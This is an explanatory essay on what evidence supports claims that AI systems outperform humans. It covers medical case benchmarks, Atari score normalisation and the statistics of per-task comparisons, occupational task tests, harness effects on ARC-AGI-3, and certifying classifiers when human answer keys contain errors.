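Physicians scored much higher when they could look things up. In 2025 they could not use any outside source, because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. They got 19.9% right. In the 2026 results, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and the internet, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports. References therefore reduced the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. Consulting a colleague might have reduced it further.

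Limited time and motivation may also have held the physicians back. In 2025 they had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor would think for longer about a puzzling hospital patient. But more effort seems very unlikely to close a gap of 47 points. The best of the 21 physicians scored 41%, and GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored higher without any special setup.

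The scoring is fairly reliable. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on a physician-written scale. A 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning the diagnosis would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one. o3 also powered the system under test, which is a slight concern. But when physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 by humans, they disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112, and in four of those o3 had been too strict.

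A language model may also have memorised the answers if it read the journal during training. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing the system, and most of these were published after the models' training data ended. The system did at least as well on them as on the older cases. This protection is probably weaker for the newer models in the 2026 results.

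Much of the system's performance comes from the underlying models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report, that GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short, simple prompt. Microsoft's system, which makes a model act as a panel of doctors, added only about four points. It raised the later GPT-5.5's score more, from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, it made little difference to either model.

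The 2025 version also measured cost. One configuration got 79.9% of cases right, with tests and visits costing an estimated $2,396 per case, while the physicians' cases cost an average of $2,963. It did better than the average physician on both accuracy and cost. But Nori and colleagues name several other measures they did not count, including the risk and discomfort of the tests and the time patients wait for results.

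A more important gap in the hard cases is that every patient has a real and usually unusual disease, so a system that suspected something rare in everyone would not score lower for it. Nori and colleagues say they could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases partly address this objection, and the lead there was smaller, at 33 points.

There is strong evidence that the system solves difficult written cases better than a generalist working alone. "Medical superintelligence" is a much bigger claim. Сизов quotes Microsoft's definition of it as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and in coordinating care. Those health systems have specialists who confer with one another, and the comparison included no such specialists.

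Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study would include people with minor complaints, whom the journal's cases leave out. But where the system and the doctors disagree, the researchers will need to find out what was wrong with the patient to tell which was right.

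## What must be shown to claim superiority across many tasks?

A policy that scores 90% of human level on nine tasks and 1,000% on a tenth has an average of 181%, although it does worse than people on nine of the ten. "Better across these tasks" can mean better on average, better on most of them or better on every one. The three policies below do the same ten tasks, with human performance set at 100%:

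| | Scores | Mean | Median | Tasks above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 90% on nine tasks, 1,000% on one | 181% | 90% | 1 |
| Policy Y | 130% on six tasks, 0% on four | 78% | 130% | 6 |
| Policy Z | 105% on all ten | 105% | 105% | 10 |

X has the highest mean and Y the highest median, but only Z beats people on every task. An employer who can automate one task and keep people on the rest would want X, while one who has to automate all ten would probably want Z.

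Rankings of language models have the same problem. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on an index that combines many tests. But Astra beats Fable on several of the firm's individual tests, including one on robotics and one on building interactive 3D scenes.

### Atari and the human-normalised score

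Researchers have used old Atari video games for years to test whether one learning method can cope with many different tasks. The raw scores are hard to combine. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, points out that scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while those in Chopper Command go up to 999,900. The usual solution is the *human-normalised score*:

$$\text{HNS}=\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score}-\text{random player's score}}$$

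A common scale sets random play at 0% and the human at 100% in each game, but it doesn't give the games equal influence on an average. In Skiing, a random player scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so the highest possible result is about 108%. In Beam Rider, DeepMind's MuZero system reached 27,469%. Over 57 games, that one result adds 482 percentage points to MuZero's average, while a perfect run in Skiing would add less than 2.

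Both figures come from *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), which describes the first system to score above the human baseline in all 57 games. Earlier systems had failed badly in a few games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point. Agent57 trains a family of policies that differ widely in how much they explore, and learns which to use in each game. It learns from the game's score, so the humans serve as a point of comparison rather than as teachers.

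| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile of the games | 117% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the higher mean and median, although it did no better than random play in the game Venture. The capped mean reverses the ranking because a huge score in one game can no longer make up for a failure in another. The capped mean reaches 100% only if the score in every game reaches 100%.

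Agent57 is a training method that produces a separate policy for each game, so the result doesn't show that any single policy can play all 57. The margins were also thin in a few games. Badia and colleagues averaged six training runs per game and reported the highest point that this average reached during training, which slightly overstates the system's performance. This hardly matters at 1,900%, but could matter where the system only just passed the human.

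### A games tester or a record holder?

The human in the standard baseline was a professional games tester, but Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the baseline a beginner's and compare it with the world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, which sets the tester's score at 100%, the median record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading algorithm at the time, had a median of about 200%, which seems well above human level. When they set the world record at 100% instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

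Later systems scored much higher, but whether they count as better than humans still depends on which humans they are compared with. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports an agent with a mean score of 10,077% on the usual scale, about a hundred times the human baseline. But the agent beat the human world record in only 24 of 57 games.

Averages can also mislead when scores are measured against records. According to Fan, Agent57's mean score was 126% on a scale where each record is 100%. Yet none of the leading algorithms of the time had broken any of at least 35 of the 57 records, so Agent57 could have broken at most 22.

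Comparing an agent with the human record is in some ways unfair to the agent. The record is the best attempt by the best of many players, while the agent's score is an average over many games. Record holders also played for hours, whereas researchers usually stop an agent after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score grows with the time allowed. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the 30-minute limit, the number of records Rainbow beat rose from one to three.

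Fan adds that a superhuman agent should learn as quickly as people do, whereas Agent57 trained for the equivalent of about 52.7 years of continuous play. Learning speed is a reasonable demand on a theory of intelligence, but a claim to play better than people doesn't depend on how long the practice took.

### What the median, interquartile mean and performance profile show

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examine how researchers summarise results like these. A few extreme tasks can dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but it doesn't reflect failures on almost half of the tasks, which is why policy Y has a median of 130% despite scoring nothing on four tasks.

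They recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If each policy in the opening example does every task twice with the same result, the interquartile mean is 90% for X, 91% for Y and 105% for Z. That order is sensible here, but a policy can fail completely on a quarter of the tasks without affecting this figure. The *optimality gap* measures such failures by averaging how far the scores fall below a target such as human level, with any score above the target counted as a shortfall of zero. The gap is 9 percentage points for X, 40 for Y and zero for Z.

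A *performance profile* keeps more of the information. For every score $\tau$, it shows the share of all runs that scored higher:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\,[x_{m,n}>\tau]$$

Here $x_{m,n}$ is the normalised score in run $n$ of task $m$, with $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each. The bracket equals 1 when the score exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. At human level, the profile is 10% for X, 60% for Y and 100% for Z. If one system's curve is above another's everywhere, the first system is better at every threshold $\tau$. Curves for real systems usually cross. In one comparison, the algorithm IQN had more runs above 200% of human level than Rainbow, but fewer runs above most lower levels.

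A profile doesn't show which tasks went badly. A policy that beats people in half of its runs on every task can have the same profile as one that always beats them on half the tasks and always loses on the others. Showing that a policy is better on every task therefore requires the results for each task.

All these summaries vary by chance from one set of runs to another. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and looked at how much the results would vary with fewer runs. Most published comparisons had used three to ten runs, but the median took 50 to 100 to become stable. The interquartile mean needs far fewer runs, which is the main practical argument for it. They also found that one algorithm had looked better than another partly because its developers reported its best score during training instead of its score at the end. When both were scored the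 same way, the supposedly weaker algorithm was probably the stronger one.

### Passing on every task

To show that a policy is better than people on every task, researchers have to test each task separately, and the policy has to pass every test. Unusually, adding tasks doesn't require a stricter threshold. If the policy is no better than people on even one task, the claim is false, and researchers will make it by mistake only if the policy passes that task's test by luck. With a 5% threshold for each test, the chance of this is at most 5%, however many tasks there are.

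The difficulty is that true claims usually fail. Suppose a policy really is better on all of 20 independent tasks, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that all 20 succeed is

$$0.8^{20}\approx 0.012$$

or about 1%. On average, 16 tasks will pass and four will not, even though the policy is better on all 20.

For an 80% chance of showing that the policy is better on all 20 tasks, each test needs about a 98.9% chance of success, because $0.989^{20}\approx 0.8$. If the policy wins 60% of its contests on each task, this takes about 380 contests per task, compared with 150 for a single task alone, and about 7,600 in total.

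"Better on most tasks" is easier to show, but counting the tasks where the policy came out ahead isn't enough. A policy that is much better than people on ten of the 20 tasks and exactly equal on the others will lead on about 15, roughly five of them by chance. One valid method is to require at least 11 tasks to pass at a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. If the policy is really better on only ten tasks, the eleventh pass must be a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive among the other ten is at most $10\times 0.5\% = 5\%$.

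Researchers who can't run either test can still report that the policy was better on 16 tasks and that the evidence on the other four was inconclusive. This is more informative than an average, and the next team can use it to decide where to collect more data.

By this standard, Agent57's result is weaker than it looks. Its average score was above the human's in all 57 games, but six runs per game are not much evidence in the games where the scores were closest.

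### Tasks outside the set

A policy that passes every test may still fail on the next task. Burden describes a task as a set of possible cases together with a distribution from which examiners draw them, such as mazes within a certain range of sizes. Test results can be generalized to untested cases only if the tested ones came from the same distribution. The same is true of whole tasks. If researchers draw 20 tasks at random from a complete list and the policy is better on all 20, they can be 95% confident that it is better on at least 86% of the list. If they chose the 20 because those were interesting or easy to score, they cannot draw that conclusion about the rest.

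Nobody has a complete list of the tasks a general-purpose system might be given. Burden notes that people can combine tasks arbitrarily, for instance by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem, and that the number of cases needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. Six features with ten settings each give a million combinations.

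The Atari games were not a random sample of games or of tasks in general. An independent company made them, which prevented researchers from designing tasks to suit their algorithms. But researchers still designed the algorithms for these particular games. Badia and colleagues concentrated on ten hard games where earlier systems had struggled. Success in all 57 is therefore weak evidence of how the same method would do in other games, let alone outside games.

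### Comparing work across occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built *GDPval* from a defined population of work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, chose the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. They collected 1,320 tasks from the resulting 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task took a person about seven hours.

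For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The models did best on tasks that take people under two hours, and the results varied a lot between occupations.

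These results are from October 2025, and much stronger models have replaced the ones tested. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score.

A higher score would not fix the weaknesses in the design. The comparison was only partly blind, because graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok's output occasionally included its name. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. The 220 tasks include just five per occupation, so even a model that won all five could have won by luck. The tasks also leave out work that depends on talking to people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

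The choice of occupations is also controversial. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to select tasks by share of GDP, since they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields. Their rival test covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection suits tracking the strongest models, but is less suitable for supporting a claim about human work in general. The best model scored 12% when the test launched in November 2026, but that score doesn't show whether people would have done better. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, so the top-ranked model was not a safe choice for every field.

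An employer may care less about whether a model's work beats a stranger's than about whether it is good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the actual work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by contrast, advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both could be right, because the tasks and the standards differ. Epoch's test shows that a high average on other tests doesn't guarantee acceptable work in a particular job, but it covers only one unusual employer, so we can't tell from it how the models would do elsewhere.

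### How the test setup changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle environments in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a special test setup. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded a score of 70.3% in the standard setup in November 2026.

The difference is largely a matter of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup, according to EconoTimes, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one, though the amount of reasoning also differed between the two runs. The adapted run cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100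 for the standard run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the setup. That seems too strong, because the adapter doesn't contain solutions to the puzzles. It lets the model remember what it was thinking, as any human player can. The adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing the model with people. When models are compared with each other, they should all have the same setup, or each should have the best one available to it.

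A perfect score here also doesn't mean that the model beat everyone on every level. On 96% of the levels in the 99.9% run, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tested. On the other 4%, the median human did at least as well. This is strong evidence that the model was better than a typical person on most levels, but it doesn't show how the model compares with the best players.

Small differences in setup matter in Atari too. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under stricter rules. One rule was that the game sometimes repeated Rainbow's previous action, so that it could not memorise a sequence of moves. Its median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%. That drop is nearly as large as the improvement from DQN, the first well-known Atari system, to Rainbow.

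### What a report should publish

A report that claims superiority across many tasks should give the result on each one, including those the policy lost, with the number of runs and how much they varied. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) does this for a successor to Agent57. After a billion frames of training, the new system scored 87,793 ± 104,612 in Bank Heist. The average is five times Agent57's final score, but the spread is larger than the average, so a single run could score very differently. Agarwal and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the results of all individual runs, so that others can calculate whichever summary they need.

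The report should also state how the researchers chose the tasks and what setup the policy and its human teachers each used. It should list any tasks the researchers excluded after seeing the results and give the reasons.

When some losses are much worse than others, a claim of superiority must account for their severity as well as their number. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to grade the severity of GPT-5's losses to human professionals. The experts most often rated its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, this suggests catastrophic errors in nearly 2% of its work. If a good result saves $100 and a catastrophe costs $10,000, then over 100 jobs with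 two catastrophes, a model would save at most $9,800 and lose $20,000.

The experts graded severity only for GPT-5's losses, so the study doesn't show how often the human professionals made catastrophic mistakes. If the professionals made more of them than GPT-5 did, GPT-5 could be the safer choice despite losing most comparisons.

Some of the recorded losses may not have been losses. In about 23% of the severity ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought the model's work was better than the human's.

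## How can a better-than-human classifier be recognised when humans wrote the answer key?

A *classifier* is a policy that puts each case into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". Researchers usually test it against labels that people gave to the same cases. These people, called *annotators*, sometimes mislabel a case, and the test then counts the classifier's correct answer as an error.

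### Why agreement rewards copying

Suppose a teacher labels a set of yes-or-no cases and gets 90% of them right. A model gets 95% right, and its mistakes are independent of the teacher's. The two give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.90\times 0.95+0.10\times 0.05=0.86$$

If the teacher's labels serve as the answer key, the model scores 86%, while an exact copy of the teacher scores 100%.

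| | True accuracy | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| A second, equally good teacher | 90% | 82% |
| The model | 95% | 86% |
| A model that is always right | 100% | 90% |
| An exact copy of the first teacher | 90% | 100% |

The first three rows are in the right order because, when errors are independent, agreement with the key rises steadily with accuracy. A flawed key then lowers every score but still ranks the candidates correctly. The copy can disrupt this ranking because its errors may not be independent of the key's. A model can average out its teachers' random mistakes, but it may also learn their consistent ones. If the same kind of people wrote the key, the model's score will reflect both its skill and the mistakes it shares with them.

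A model's accuracy can be higher than the rate at which its annotators agree with each other. In the table, the two teachers agree on only 82% of cases, but the model is right on 95%. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, argue that some researchers are wrong to treat annotator agreement as the highest accuracy a model could reach.

### Can agreement alone prove that a model is better?

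Xu and colleagues look for an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotator's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, even though nobody knows the true labels.

Let $h_i$ be the label from annotator $i$, $y$ the true label and $p_i$ the annotator's accuracy. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so

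$$P(h_i=h_j)\;\ge\;P(h_i=y\mid h_j=y)\,p_j\;\ge\;p_i\,p_j$$

The second step assumes that annotators are *positively correlated*, meaning that each is at least as likely to be right on cases that another got right as on cases in general. This is plausible because some cases are easy for everyone. Averaging over all pairs of the $K$ annotators, including each one paired with themselves, gives an upper bound on their average accuracy $\bar p$:

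$$\bar p\;\le\;U=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(h_i=h_j)}$$

In words, the average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the mean pairwise agreement.

This bound holds without the assumption. If a share $s$ of the annotators is right about a case, at least a share $s^2$ of the pairs agree on it, because everyone who is right gives the same label. The average of $s$ over all cases is $\bar p$, so the average of $s^2$ is at least $\bar p^2$. The bound therefore also covers annotators who know different things, such as a lawyer and a doctor.

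For the lower bound, let $m$ be the model's label and $g$ the pooled label, for instance the annotators' majority vote. The model and the pool agree when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer:

$$L=P(m=g)=P(m=g=y)+P(m=g\ne y)\;\le\;P(m=g=y)+P(m=y,\ g\ne y)=P(m=y)$$

The inequality rests on a second assumption. When the pool is wrong, the model must be at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the pool's mistake. Xu and colleagues call their assumption mild, since even random guessing satisfies it. (They compare the right answer with any single wrong label. For yes-or-no questions this is the same thing, but with more categories the proof needs the version given here.)

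If annotators are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, any two of them agree on 82% of cases, so $U=\sqrt{0.82+0.18/K}$. A majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, so for the model that is right 95% of the time, $L=0.972\times0.95+0.028\times0.05=0.925$.

| Annotators | Majority vote is right | Average annotator is at most | Model is at least | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
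| 3 | 97.2% | .938 | .925 | No |
| 5 | 99.1% | .925 | .942 | Yes |
| 9 | 99.9% | .917 | .949 | Yes |

Extra annotators help by making the pooled labels more accurate and by reducing the influence of pairs in which an annotator trivially agrees with themselves. The model is equally good in all three rows, so failing to certify it is not evidence that it is worse than people.

These figures assume that the agreement rates are known exactly. For a finite test, Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability that an average over $N$ independent cases exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$. They subtract a margin from the model's bound, add a margin to the annotators' bound, and check that the model's bound is still higher. In the example with nine annotators, 95% confidence requires about 4,100 cases, or 37,000 labels.

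### What the method found

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on two tasks with known answers. They generated 100 pictures for each task, with 20 to 40 coloured shapes per picture, and asked ten online workers which colour or shape was most common. The average worker was right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes. In both tasks, the bounds stayed on the correct side of the true accuracies.

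The better of two image models passed the annotators' upper bound with more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes. A weaker model was only slightly better than people at colours, and the method could not clearly show the difference.

They then applied the method to published results on three language tasks. In SST-2 and SST-5, a classifier labels how positive or negative a text's opinion is, using two categories in SST-2 and five in SST-5. In SNLI, it labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

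| | SST-2 | SST-5 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators per item | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Proven upper bound for the average annotator | .960 | .790 | .904 |
| Approximate upper bound | .939 | .660 | .879 |
| Best model's agreement with the pooled labels | .971 | .591 | .919 |

StructBERT on SST-2 and SemBERT on SNLI, the best models on those datasets, exceeded even the proven bound. No model came close on SST-5, but the test is weak there because the dataset has three annotators and five categories.

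The reported confidence was .9999 for SemBERT and .62 for StructBERT. These figures use the approximate bound, which leaves out each annotator's pairing with themselves. This bound is tighter than the proven one but can be wrong. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on 50% of yes-or-no cases. The approximate bound is $\sqrt{0.5}=.71$, which is below their average accuracy of .75. With the proven bound, the same calculation gives SemBERT a confidence of at most about .71 and StructBERT none.

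But Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. SemBERT's agreement over 10,000 items has a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points, and it exceeds the proven bound by 1.5 points. The main reason to doubt the SNLI result is therefore the second assumption rather than chance.

### What if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes?

Suppose nine annotators all answer the same 90% of questions correctly. The other 10% are trick questions, which each annotator has only a 30% chance of getting right, so their average accuracy is 93%. A model trained on labels from such people gives the most popular answer, so it misses every trick question and is right 90% of the time.

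The annotators' majority usually falls for the trick questions too, so the model agrees with it on 99.0% of all questions. The upper bound for the average annotator is 98.1%. The method therefore certifies the model as better than the average annotator, although it is 3 percentage points worse.

The tests with coloured shapes could not reveal this problem, because the image models learned from other generated pictures, not from the workers' answers, and so had little opportunity to pick up the workers' mistakes. When the majority of workers was wrong about a shape, the weaker model was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 89%, but there were few such cases because the tests used only 100 pictures.

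A model trained on human labels is much more likely to violate the assumption. Its true accuracy equals its agreement with the pool, plus the share of cases where it is right and the pool is wrong, minus the share where it repeats the pool's mistake. SemBERT scored 1.5 points above the proven bound, which is 150 of the 10,000 items. The proof would fail if SemBERT repeated the pool's mistakes on over 150 more items than it corrected.

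There is reason to suspect something like this happened. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes models that do surprisingly well on several datasets of this kind when given only the second of the two sentences. Crowd workers who had to write a contradiction often added a negative word, and a model can learn that pattern without comparing the sentences. This makes SemBERT's lead of 1.5 points hard to trust, though it doesn't show that SemBERT was worse than people.

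Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels to check the assumptions. The useful cases are those where the pool is wrong, which are rare if the pool is accurate. If it is wrong 5% of the time, finding 50 mistakes requires verifying about 1,000 cases.

Even a valid certificate shows only that the model is better than the average annotator. If one of the nine annotators in the earlier example were right 98% of the time, the method would still certify the model, although that person is more accurate. The majority vote of all nine is more accurate still, at 99.9%.

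### The language tests that models "passed"

By 2023, specialised language models had overtaken the human scores on several well-known tests. On SuperGLUE, one of the five leading systems beat the human score on six of the ten language tasks. Declerck and colleagues examined how researchers had obtained the human scores and concluded that the claims of superhuman understanding had no adequate basis.

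Some of the answer keys were wrong. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. Another item asks what affects an object's motion, and its key accepts "Mass of the object" but rejects "The object's mass". A person who understands the text cannot predict such answers, but a model may learn patterns in how the annotators worked.

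Declerck and colleagues also gave 25 people at a conference six items from a task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to the key, "fall" means the same in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. The majority disagreed with the key on three of the six items. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate, and these were presumably chosen because they were debatable.

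In seven of the ten tasks, the human score was based on 3% to 40% of the test items, while the systems answered all of them. For BoolQ, the task with the shower gel question, people answered 100 of 3,245 questions and scored 89.0%. That score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best system, at 92.4%, leads by little more than one standard error.

The annotators may not have tried very hard, either. Their average pay was $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading task where systems beat people, and as high as $23.75 on other tasks. The researchers never reported the pay for some tasks, including MultiRC, another reading task where systems had a large lead over people.

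Declerck and colleagues cite an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, that looked only at items on which five annotators agreed unanimously. People's results improved relative to the systems' by more than 3 points on average. On some tasks the systems did worse on these clear items than on the full test, which is what one would expect if they had learned quirks of the faulty labels. (Unanimous items also favour people by construction, because they are the ones people find easy to agree on.)

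These criticisms don't show that people were better. Declerck and colleagues say that new experiments are needed to settle the question. Today's general-purpose models are far stronger than the specialised systems of 2023, so the paper's lasting value is its explanation of how a human score can be too low.

### Relabelling ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and its 50,000 validation images have long been a standard test of image recognition. To label them, researchers searched the web for a category and asked people whether each picture showed it, without showing them the other categories. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found a feather boa labelled "quill". Many pictures show several objects but have only one official label.

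Claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet first appeared in early 2015. The commonly used human score came from one person who had labelled 1,500 images. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) sought a better comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of them reviewed every answer that 72 models had given on about 40,000 images and allowed more than one correct label per image. Five people then trained on the categories, using a labelling guide and up to 100 example pictures per category, and labelled 2,000 images over 28 days.

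The five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the systems of early 2015, which reversed the earlier verdict. The new labels are only part of the reason, because these people were also much better prepared. Against the best model of 2020, the result depends on which person and which images one chooses:

| | Original ImageNet images | Newly collected images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
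| Average of the five people | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.7% |

On the original images, the model matched the five people's average accuracy but was less accurate than three of them. On new images, collected for an earlier study by almost the same procedure as the originals, it was less accurate than all five. Testing only on the original images would have hidden this weakness.

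The five labelers also co-wrote the study and reviewed the final answer key. To limit bias, they judged their labels mixed with answers from models and could not see which labels were their own. Two of them had never seen the test images before, and both were more accurate than the best model.

Beyer and colleagues asked whether models had become more accurate than the original labels. They collected new judgments from five people per image and looked at the cases where a model's answer differed from the original label. In these cases, early models were right less often than the original label, but the best recent models were right more often. Several models had therefore surpassed the test's human labels after learning largely from labels of the same kind.

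But the models had apparently also learned which of several correct labels the annotators tended to use. A picture of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well, and all four labels are correct. A model that chose among the correct labels at random would match the official label "desktop computer" in about 30% of these pictures. Two leading models matched it in 71%.

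This can matter a lot when researchers compare different kinds of models. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of the images and tested 13 models. EVA-02, trained directly on ImageNet labels, stayed in first place overall. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, nearly halving its gap with EVA-02.

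On images with a single correct label where the original label was wrong, the ranking nearly reversed. EVA-02 fell from first to twelfth, and InternVL3.5, another general-purpose model, rose from eleventh to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, since any model that matches the original label on these images must be wrong. It still shows that the same models can rank very differently depending on whose mistakes are in the answer key.

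### How many errors do current tests contain?

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, extended the relabelling to all 50,000 images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet category. A third of the images have more than one correct label.

Earlier estimates for other tests were lower. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) put the average error rate across ten common test sets at 3.3% or more. The ranking of the models tested did not change after correction. More recent audits vary a lot:

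- *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of 69,168 questions from tests of Arabic language models. It removed 5.3% of them overall, but 18.2% in one medical test. About half of the removed questions had a wrong official answer. The paper also cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, contain errors.
- *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports likely errors in 279 of the 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations, or 26.6%. An AI auditor flagged them, and physicians agreed with it in all seven reviews of its findings.
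- Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an AI auditor on 168 tests. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance on two tests of coding and computer use by almost 10% and changed the order of the models.

Wrong labels can also spread when the makers of new tests copy older datasets without checking them. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some errors to this kind of copying. Land's method flags a question if the set of models that get it right looks suspicious. For instance, the key may be wrong if strong models fail a question that weak models pass. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

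Errors in the answer key matter most when scores are high. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores about 95%, and a person who scores 96% must have repeated some of the key's mistakes. Two models that score 60% and 80% are much easier to tell apart than two that score near 95%.

*From Small to Large* (2026) tested whether a key is likely to be wrong when many models reject it. An AI auditor judged the official answers to 612 medical questions without seeing the answers of the 12 models tested. A second AI reviewer then tried to defend each official answer that the auditor had criticised. On 94 questions, none of the models gave the official answer and at least eight agreed on the same alternative. The auditor's criticism of the key survived the reviewer's defence on 59 of these questions. Broad agreement among models is therefore a good reason to recheck a key,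 but not to overrule it.

Removing all 125 questions with a confirmed criticism raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left their ranking almost unchanged. Label errors don't always change how models rank, but a gain of that size could determine whether a model exceeds a human score.

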